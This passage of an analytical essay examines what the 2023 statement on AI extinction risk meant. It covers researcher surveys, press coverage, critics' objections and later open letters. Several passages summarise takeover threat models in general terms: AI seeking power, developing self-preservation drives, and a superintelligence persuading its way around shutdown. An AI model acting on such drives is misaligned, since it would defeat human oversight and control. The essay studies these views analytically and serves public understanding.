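AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a much larger survey in October 2023, less than five months after the statement appeared. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, contacted people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They had working email addresses for 18,459 researchers and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. Katja Grace, the lead author, had signed the statement. The invitations described the subject vaguely so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to take part, and the team offered most recipients $50 for answering.

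They asked each participant one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
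| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, for example, the median is 5% but the mean is 17.2%. The median of one in twenty is therefore a better guide than the mean of one in six to how likely the typical AI researcher thought extinction was.

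The answers also depended on the wording. The median probability of extinction was twice as high when the question mentioned loss of control as when it asked about AI advances of every kind. It should not have been higher, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and people could also misuse it. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

Limiting the question to the next hundred years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which suggests that respondents thought most of the danger lay within that period.

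Grace and colleagues also asked participants to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example, the median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The low mean is odd because the assumption removes one reason for a low estimate, the chance that nobody ever builds such machines. Participants may have given lower numbers because they had to leave room for four other outcomes.

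They also cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples.

These percentages are imprecise, but however Grace and colleagues asked the question, most participants put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more. In the three versions in the table, between 41% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Signatory B, the imaginary person who had ample reason to sign with an estimate of 0.9%, was less worried than most of these researchers. An AI researcher could therefore sign the statement and mean it literally without holding an unusual view. The main reservation is that the questions covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone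 who expected AI to rule over a surviving humanity would also have given a high number.

The survey is much less useful for deciding which systems people feared. All three questions referred to "future" AI, so respondents could not say whether GPT-4 was already an extinction risk.

### Timing and other fears in the survey

Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at everything, a stricter standard than AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task, but not until 2116 for every occupation. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the researchers could not explain the gap of about 70 years. The forecast for tasks also depended on the format of the question. Participants who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates gave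 answers that implied 34 years.

The best-known signatories probably expected powerful AI sooner than their colleagues did. Bengio's range for superhuman AI, 5 to 20 years, ends in 2043, before the earlier of the survey's two dates. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Bengio did not require AI to be better at everything. The wider field's forecasts were getting closer to his, though. A year earlier, the same question about tasks had produced a date of 2060.

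Researchers in general were at least as concerned about less drastic harms. Grace and colleagues listed eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. About 86% of participants chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These answers do not show whether participants thought a scenario was likely or only that it would be terrible if it happened.

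They also asked what at least some of the most advanced systems would be like in 2043. More than 82% of participants thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, which was Barto's worry. Participants rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely of the eleven traits listed, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. This trait is central to Hinton's account of how AI might take over. So most researchers accepted that AI would do what people asked in ways they did not want, but were more doubtful that this would lead it to seek power.

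Some people who signed the statement also answered the survey. Hundreds of participants let Grace and colleagues thank them by name, and more than a dozen of those names are also on the center's list, including Bengio, Hendrycks, Rosman and the computer scientist Jeff Clune. Rosman signed both texts, gave an interview about one of them and answered the survey. But the researchers had promised participants that the results would be anonymous, so readers cannot compare the signatories' answers with everyone else's.

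### Tools and agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) focuses more on why experts disagree than on how likely they thought a catastrophe was. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. About 9%, at most about ten people, worked on AI safety, and most of them came from the fellowship that supported the research.

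The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that catastrophic risks were generally overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to think that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An individual could hold beliefs from both clusters.

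Field also found that many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Hinton's argument about power relies on this idea, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. A smaller share, 33%, knew at most the name of the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI pursue what people value.

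People who knew more about these ideas were more worried, and Field concluded that some scepticism might come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is modest, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are generally overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared). The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

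The two clusters leave out an important group, people who regard AI as a tool and still expect a catastrophe, such as someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a virus. Amodei's medium-term fear was of this kind, and so was Isola's fear of an arms race.

Field reports that 42% of the experts surveyed agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both. An expert who held both views could have signed the statement without having AGI in mind.

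Some written answers were directly relevant to the dispute about the statement. Field asked what people most often got wrong about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent complained that people assumed the warnings were only about large language models. Another said the mistake was to expect disaster from a rogue AI, when it was more likely to come from the slow accumulation of harms such as fake news and inequality. This is close to Kasirzadeh's view. Field published only a selection of the answers, so they show that some experts held each opinion, but not how many.

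### Newer surveys and the problem of self-selection

The October 2023 survey is still the usual reference point for AI researchers' views on extinction. In November 2026, for example, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models one of the survey's questions and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023 in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

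In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an expert panel. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median panellist expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This implies very large effects within 15 years, but a technology can be that important without threatening anyone's life. The same review cautions that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

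Signatories are likely to differ from survey samples in the opposite direction, because they put their names to a warning. A public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gives some idea of how large such a difference can be. The organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers, and a median between 40% and 60%, compared with 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. But they were also not AI researchers as a group, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years later, when AI was far more capable.

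Self-selection could have made the statement's signatories more worried than the field as a whole. Suppose that half of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and half put it lower. If 10% of the more worried half signed and only 1% of the less worried half did, 50 of the 55 signatories, or 91%, would come from the more worried half. A survey of all 1,000 researchers would then badly understate how worried the signatories were.

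The AI Impacts figures are therefore a reasonable rough lower bound for the estimates of the AI researchers who signed. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little, and people who sign a public warning have presumably thought about its subject more than most. But a higher probability does not show which kind of AI a person has in mind. The statement could have attracted people who feared superintelligence, people who feared engineered viruses, or both, and no survey of the whole field can show in what proportions.

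The surveys also leave out most of the signatories CAIS listed as "Other Notable Figures", because they would not normally have published at an AI conference. Many of them seem never to have explained why they signed.

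## How critics and journalists read the statement

Most people who heard about the statement saw a headline and a few paragraphs of news, and never read a signatory's explanation of it. Reporters had to write those stories within hours from the one-sentence statement, a press release and a list of signatories.

### Headlines and opening paragraphs

The Guardian's headline, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (Abdul, 2023), stayed closest to the statement, nearly paraphrasing it and adding nothing about timing or the kind of AI. CNN's headline the next day, *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction* (Darcy, 2023), continued with a question about whether people were taking the warning seriously enough.

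A New York broadcaster ran the Associated Press report under the headline *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), which put the danger in the present tense. The report said worries about AI "outsmarting humans and running wild" had intensified with the rise of chatbots such as ChatGPT. This was true; chatbots had changed Hinton's mind, for example. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that the chatbots themselves might run wild.

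*Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), a story from the American public broadcaster NPR carried by MPR News, opened by saying that AI models "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us" and that limits were needed to stop them taking control or destroying the world. Hinton had told NPR something similar in an interview that the story quoted. The statement uses neither "soon" nor "smarter", so NPR's audience heard one signatory's view as the view of all of them.

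ABC News mixed present and future AI the most. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, began with "the threat of mass extinction posed by artificial intelligence". He later explained that ChatGPT could write an essay on Shakespeare or a set of travel tips, and that AI-generated content had raised fears of misinformation and hate speech. He did not say whether systems like ChatGPT were the ones that might cause extinction.

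The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* opened without saying when the risk would arise or what type of system would pose it. It then listed some of CAIS's scenarios, including drug-discovery tools being used to make chemical weapons and humanity becoming as dependent on machines as in the film *Wall-E*. It distinguished current from future AI only when it turned to the critics. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told the BBC earlier that "current AI is nowhere near capable enough for these risks to materialise". Hinton and Bengio would have agreed with most of that, but in the article it looks like a rebuttal of them.

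Roose was more careful. He opened with "might one day" and noted that sceptics worried more about short-term problems with existing systems. But he also wrote that some people believed AI could "eventually" become powerful enough to cause society-wide disruption "within a few years", which leaves the timing rather unclear.

A small editorial change at Gizmodo turned a warning about AI into a warning about ChatGPT. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, wrote an article for The Conversation that several sites reprinted. On Freethink, the title begins "If we're going to label AI an 'extinction risk'". Gizmodo ran the article as *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, with a line under the headline that refers instead to "AIs like ChatGPT". Cristianini's text mentions ChatGPT only as a product of Sam Altman's company.

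This vagueness was common in coverage of AI at the time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news stories from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that journalists had begun to mention "AI risks" and "AI dangers" more often without saying what they were.

### Experts who read the same sentence differently

Academics who commented on the statement also disagreed about whether it meant current or future AI. RMIT, a university in Melbourne, published several of its researchers' reactions in *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*. Matt Duckham called the comparison with war and pandemics absurd because "this technology is just statistical models of word frequencies". Matthew Warren asked, "Will these generative AI models end humanity?" and answered no. Both were judging the systems of 2023. Their colleague Lisa Given objected that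 such warnings could create panic about "future, potential technologies that may never materialise".

Experts in Britain disagreed just as widely in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments the Science Media Centre gathered for journalists. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute took the statement as another version of the story in which AI surpasses human intelligence and threatens humanity. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a roboticist at the University of Surrey, thought the headlines had misled people into imagining a takeover. He read the statement as a warning about the misuse of current AI, such as drug-discovery software used to develop chemical weapons. None of that is in the statement, so he was probably reading it together with CAIS's web page of eight risks, which used the same example.

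What the statement meant, whether it was true, and whether it was wise to publish are separate questions. Critics often moved between objections on all three within a paragraph, and a good argument for one objection can look like support for the others. Duckham's remark about word frequencies, if correct, is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT could end humanity, but it would show that the statement was false only if the statement was about ChatGPT. Somebody could also accept that future AI might cause extinction and still think that CAIS should not have published the statement, because the warning would help the companies that signed it.

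### The shutdown dilemma

On the day of the statement's release, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and Narayanan published an argument that was mainly about whether extinction deserved to be a global priority. Lazar and colleagues held that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They then asked whether the signatories believed that "existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe us all out". Their argument can be set out as a dilemma:

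1. If signatories believe this, company heads should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Researchers should stop trying to make existing systems safe and call for their elimination.
2. If signatories think the danger is further off, other risks from AI are more urgent and should come first.
3. So either the industry's leaders are not acting on their belief, or extinction should not have the priority that the statement gives it.

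Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* that people would know the statement was more than theatre when its signatories "quit their jobs, unplug the data centers" and acted to stop AI development. She compared them to a US president who publishes a plea for someone to issue an executive order. Goudarzi similarly argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI isn't a natural disaster like a tsunami, so if its builders are so worried, perhaps they should slow or stop its development.

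The usual reply is that a company that stops alone leaves AI development to its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies are building dangerous AI. Four are careless and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, while the fifth is careful and has a 0.2% chance. The total risk is about 4.1% a year. If the careful company closes and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3.9%. But if its staff and customers move to the other four, and this raises each one's risk to 1.1%, the total rises to 4.3%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed open.

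So believing that danger is near does not always require a company to shut down unilaterally. But this defence is suspiciously convenient, because every company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and then nobody stops. It also doesn't excuse a company from seeking a halt that binds everyone. Whittaker's comparison is unfair to any one of the company heads, because an American president can give orders to the whole government, whereas Altman could not give orders to Google. It is fairer to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together, because they could have used the occasion to propose a joint halt.

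Another problem with the first half of the argument is that Lazar and colleagues group existing systems with their immediate successors. Someone who fears only the next model has no reason to switch off GPT-4, but should want a pause in training. Bengio had publicly asked for one, so the charge of inconsistency hardly applies to him. Most professors also have no data centre to shut down.

The second half depends on how long preparation takes. If the safety research and a treaty take 15 years, governments can wait five years if the dangerous system is 20 years away, but they are already five years late if it is 10 years away. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought AGI was "not imminent" and probably wouldn't come from language models alone. Yet he told the Science Media Centre that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", because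 international negotiations are slow and complex. Bengio asked whether people should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change was already causing droughts.

Lazar and colleagues could answer that nobody can prepare for a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. Bengio considered a version of this objection, in which a sceptic asks whether anyone could have written aeroplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He replied that regulators can require audits, licences and tests of what a system can do without knowing exactly how a future system will work. Lazar and colleagues did not really disagree with this. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and also "put us in a robust position to address new ones". The remaining dispute is mostly about which problem should get attention and money first, and their point that society can reduce present harms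 immediately is still a good argument.

The dilemma also left out people who expected the danger in about five to ten years, beyond the next model but too soon to be called distant. Several of the most prominent signatories gave dates in or near that range. Lazar and colleagues thought that "most signatories" believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a significant scientific advance. They presented this as their own impression, cited no survey, and published it within hours of the list. Schneier agreed with them, and the estimate may well be right about many of the other signatories.

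### The person with an AI

Apart from the question of timing, Lazar and colleagues objected that "risk from AI" was ambiguous but implied an autonomous machine that goes rogue. They thought that whatever harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help.

This is plausible for engineered viruses, and close to what Hendrycks and Amodei said, since an AI acting alone would first have to find a laboratory or people willing to work for it. But it is a weak objection to the statement, because "from AI" covers misuse too. It counts against people who wanted to spend everything on preventing a machine takeover, which the statement didn't ask for.

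The human route also doesn't completely replace the other one. Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves, whereas in Hinton's and Bengio's scenarios the catastrophe can happen without anybody wanting it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered a broader version of the objection, that AI is dangerous only because people are reckless, malicious or short-sighted, so society should work on those failings and needn't spend much on takeover scenarios. They accepted that this could reduce many serious risks, but pointed out that a regulator might have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. And if every careless decision by an AI developer counts as human failing, then the claim that human failing causes the danger is true of any technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

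### Critics who saw no route to extinction

Other critics addressed whether the statement was true. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote to his readers the following week in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He listed bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentrated power as real risks, but thought AI did far more good than harm. He found some merit in the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, so he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

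Cristianini told the Science Media Centre that he could imagine some abstract scenarios himself, but that the burden was on the people who wrote the statement, who had given "not a single indication" of how eight billion people would die. He said that unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination certainly wouldn't kill everyone. He noted that senators had twice asked Altman for his worst-case scenario two weeks earlier, and that Altman had replied only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

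Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, went furthest, saying that there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one" and that the risks came mostly from "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". He was thinking of inaccurate and prejudiced systems that police forces, courts, employers and airports already used.

Cristianini was right that the statement does not describe how AI could cause extinction. DW noticed the same gap on the day of release and reported Bengio's scenarios, which CAIS had discussed shortly before. Some signatories had therefore explained their concerns outside the statement, but readers could not know whether the others accepted Bengio's explanation. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, gave the Science Media Centre examples involving both future and existing AI. A superintelligence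 with internet access might devise a succession of deadly viruses and find a way to have them made. Existing AI might produce enough fake evidence to tip a conflict into nuclear war. He thought people could counter the second danger as it developed, while threats from future AI might appear much more suddenly.

Another group of critics accepted that superintelligence was possible but thought people would have plenty of chances to stop it. As Swoboda and colleagues recount, the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt once asked whether people wouldn't simply notice and switch the machines off. Blake Richards and others argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its power and chips until somebody had automated the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues replied that a superintelligence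 would by definition be very good at persuasion and planning, so it would probably get around these obstacles. They had more confidence in decisions made before anyone builds one. Pinker's advice is about those decisions, but it works only if everybody follows it.

The sharpest disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the statement, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cited the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual figure at about one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggested a standard at least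 as strict as that of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. The median answer among AI researchers, 5%, is 500,000 times that rate.

Price's principle shows that someone who wants to dismiss the risk must be very confident. Ng and Cristianini were only puzzled, and neither claimed to be that confident. Sharkey seems to have claimed it, but he didn't explain in his short comment how he had ruled the danger out. But the principle needs a believable probability, or anyone could demand action by inventing a large enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI were "very far from tiny". That answer relies on experts' guesses, and Cristianini could fairly ask what those guesses were based on if the experts could not describe how extinction would happen.

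### The charges of distraction and hype

Many critics thought CAIS should not have published the statement, whether or not it was true. Whittaker told Fast Company that such statements drew the debate towards threats from future systems and away from lost jobs, copyright infringement and privacy violations. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on ethical AI, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", including exploited labour and stolen data.

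The journal *Nature* took this side in an editorial that June, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In a passage Price quotes, it compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors' two main complaints were that talk of doomsday encouraged countries to race each other to develop AI, and that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

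The hype charge is about motives and takes two forms. The first is that fear is good marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's terrifying power "serves your marketing strategy". The second is that companies ask for regulation so that they can help write it. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz thought social media companies had done this before, and pointed out that CAIS's funding was opaque. Critics could also point to Altman, who had told senators he favoured licences for AI developers, then threatened to withdraw from the European Union if it regulated too much, and soon partly took back the threat.

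These suspicions are reasonable about company heads, but they don't explain why people with nothing to sell signed. Bengio noted that more than a hundred professors had done so. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also doubt that talk of extinction drove the boom in investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. A self-interested warning can also be correct. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the interviewer reminded him that people who had helped build the atomic bomb founded his magazine.

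### What the experiments found

The distraction charge is partly a psychological claim that researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

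Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

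As expected, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction charge were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from those of people who had read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some differences would appear by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

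| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
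| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more convinced that AI could cause immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

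This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. They were also members of an online panel, not legislators with limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to research funding, political agendas or regulators' attention. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

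Whittaker and Baker were worried mostly about institutions. Ng gave a concrete example of their concern, saying that regulators have less time for data privacy or antitrust when they work on preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons. An article in Scientific American criticised the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023 for hinting at theoretical apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks.

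The evidence on institutions is less systematic. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but these events are on public record. Existential risk does not seem to have dominated news coverage either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news stories from six regions by the risks they discussed, and existential risks accounted for at most 9.0% in any region. None of this shows what regulators would have done if CAIS had never published the statement, so a modest amount of distraction remains possible.

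### Whether it was wise to publish

The statement quickly got politicians to talk about extinction. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told reporters that people would be concerned by reports of existential risks "like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at this "very carefully". Bengio thought the attention was speeding up regulation in general, and that this helped efforts to address current harms more than anything before it had. Hendrycks had argued that society could deal with current harms and the risk of extinction at once.

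The public was fairly receptive too. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of 1,001 American voters polled in July 2023 agreed with the statement's exact wording. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Like the signatures, these responses don't show which kind of AI people had in mind.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives. Based on tests of messages with 1,063 people, it recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This advice is for campaigners who want to mobilise the public, whereas CAIS had said it wanted to show how many experts were worried, and a message about job losses would not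 have served that purpose.

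## What signatories signed and said afterwards

Someone who warned about superintelligence in 2026 may have begun to worry about it only in 2025. Later remarks therefore support a reading of the statement only when they match what the same person said in 2023. Krueger's 2026 testimony about his motives may likewise reflect views he formed later, and he may misremember his earlier ones, since people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. A later remark that does match makes it less likely that the earlier one was a passing mood.

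### Two later texts that named their target

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute released a new statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the statement built on earlier open letters, including the Center's own from 2023.

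*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch announcement (Hardin, now dated 2026), defined superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". No system of 2023 came close to that, so a reader could hardly mistake the text for a warning about GPT-4. The threshold for superintelligence is still unclear, because Bloomberg described it as "vastly more capable than humans". A machine slightly better than the best people at most desk work would meet the institute's definition but not Bloomberg's.

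The 2023 signatories had accepted a risk of extinction without specifying what kind of AI might cause it. The 2025 signatories named superintelligence, but each needed to believe in only one of the dangers Hardin listed, which included lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security risks and "the possibility of human extinction". Although the 2025 text named future AI, it also attracted people who were thinking about present harms. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and said that this was what technology companies really meant by superintelligence.

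The signatories also differed somewhat on what they had asked for. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but the Center for AI Safety headed its report "Bipartisan Coalition for Superintelligence Moratorium".

The other text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is an open letter about AI that does AI research. It was published on 28 July 2026 by 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI. They wrote that their companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

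The request was cautious. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as asking for help slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise stressed that the employees were not calling for a change of pace now. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026).

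In their letter, the employees identified a kind of system, a mechanism (loss of control) and a rough date, but they did not mention extinction. CAIS had included none of those three details in its sentence.

### Who signed which

At least 15 signatories of the 2023 statement also signed one of the later texts. Hardin names Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, as signatories of the 2025 text. The Future of Life Institute adds the musician Grimes and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI in 2023, and DIGIT adds Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Willison reports that Sutskever signed the employees' letter. The other seven people in the second row are among the first 20 names shown on the letter's web page.

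| Signatories of the 2023 statement | 2025 call for a prohibition | 2026 employees' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Beall, Grimes, Mostaque, Tallinn | Signed | Open only to employees of leading AI companies |
| Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Sutskever, Anca Dragan, Dawn Song | Not among the names the institute publicised | Signed |
| Altman, Hassabis | Not among the names the institute publicised | Not among the 20 names displayed first |

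Hinton and Bengio were not eligible to sign the employees' letter, so their absence from it is not evidence of their views. The absence of the chief executives Altman, Amodei and Hassabis is more informative. The Future of Life Institute drew attention to Mostaque and another AI executive, and to researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so it would hardly have left out these three if they had signed. Some employees of these companies therefore supported a prohibition that their chief executives apparently did not.

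A few signatories gave reasons. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another company by 2026, signed the employees' letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. CAIS had also used the phrase "common knowledge" in its 2023 preamble. Schulman did not explain why he signed the 2023 statement, but his later reason suggests he valued such lists of signatures partly for what other people could learn from them.

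Song, a Berkeley professor who also works for Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents could find and exploit flaws in real software. Her fear was about systems that existed in 2026. It isn't good evidence of what she meant when she signed in 2023, because the models of that year were much weaker at such work.

Beall supported the 2025 text partly because other people were frightened. He said it was prudent to listen "when AI researchers warn of extinction and tech leaders build doomsday bunkers". This is a good reason to sign, but anyone who signs for that reason is relying on the experts' judgement about which systems are dangerous. If many of the public figures on the 2023 list did the same, their signatures add little independent evidence about AI.

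### What a disagreement over policy can show

People who agree about how dangerous the race to superintelligence is can still disagree about prohibiting it. Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction at 10% if companies keep racing. The first thinks a prohibition would hold and would cut the risk to 2%. The second gives it only an even chance of holding and thinks that, if it failed, a secretive government would build superintelligence first, with a 25% risk of extinction. The second person therefore expects a prohibition to raise the risk to 13.5% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 25%) and refuses to sign, while the first signs.

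Amodei's objection resembles the second person's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserted this optimism about safety more than he argued for it.

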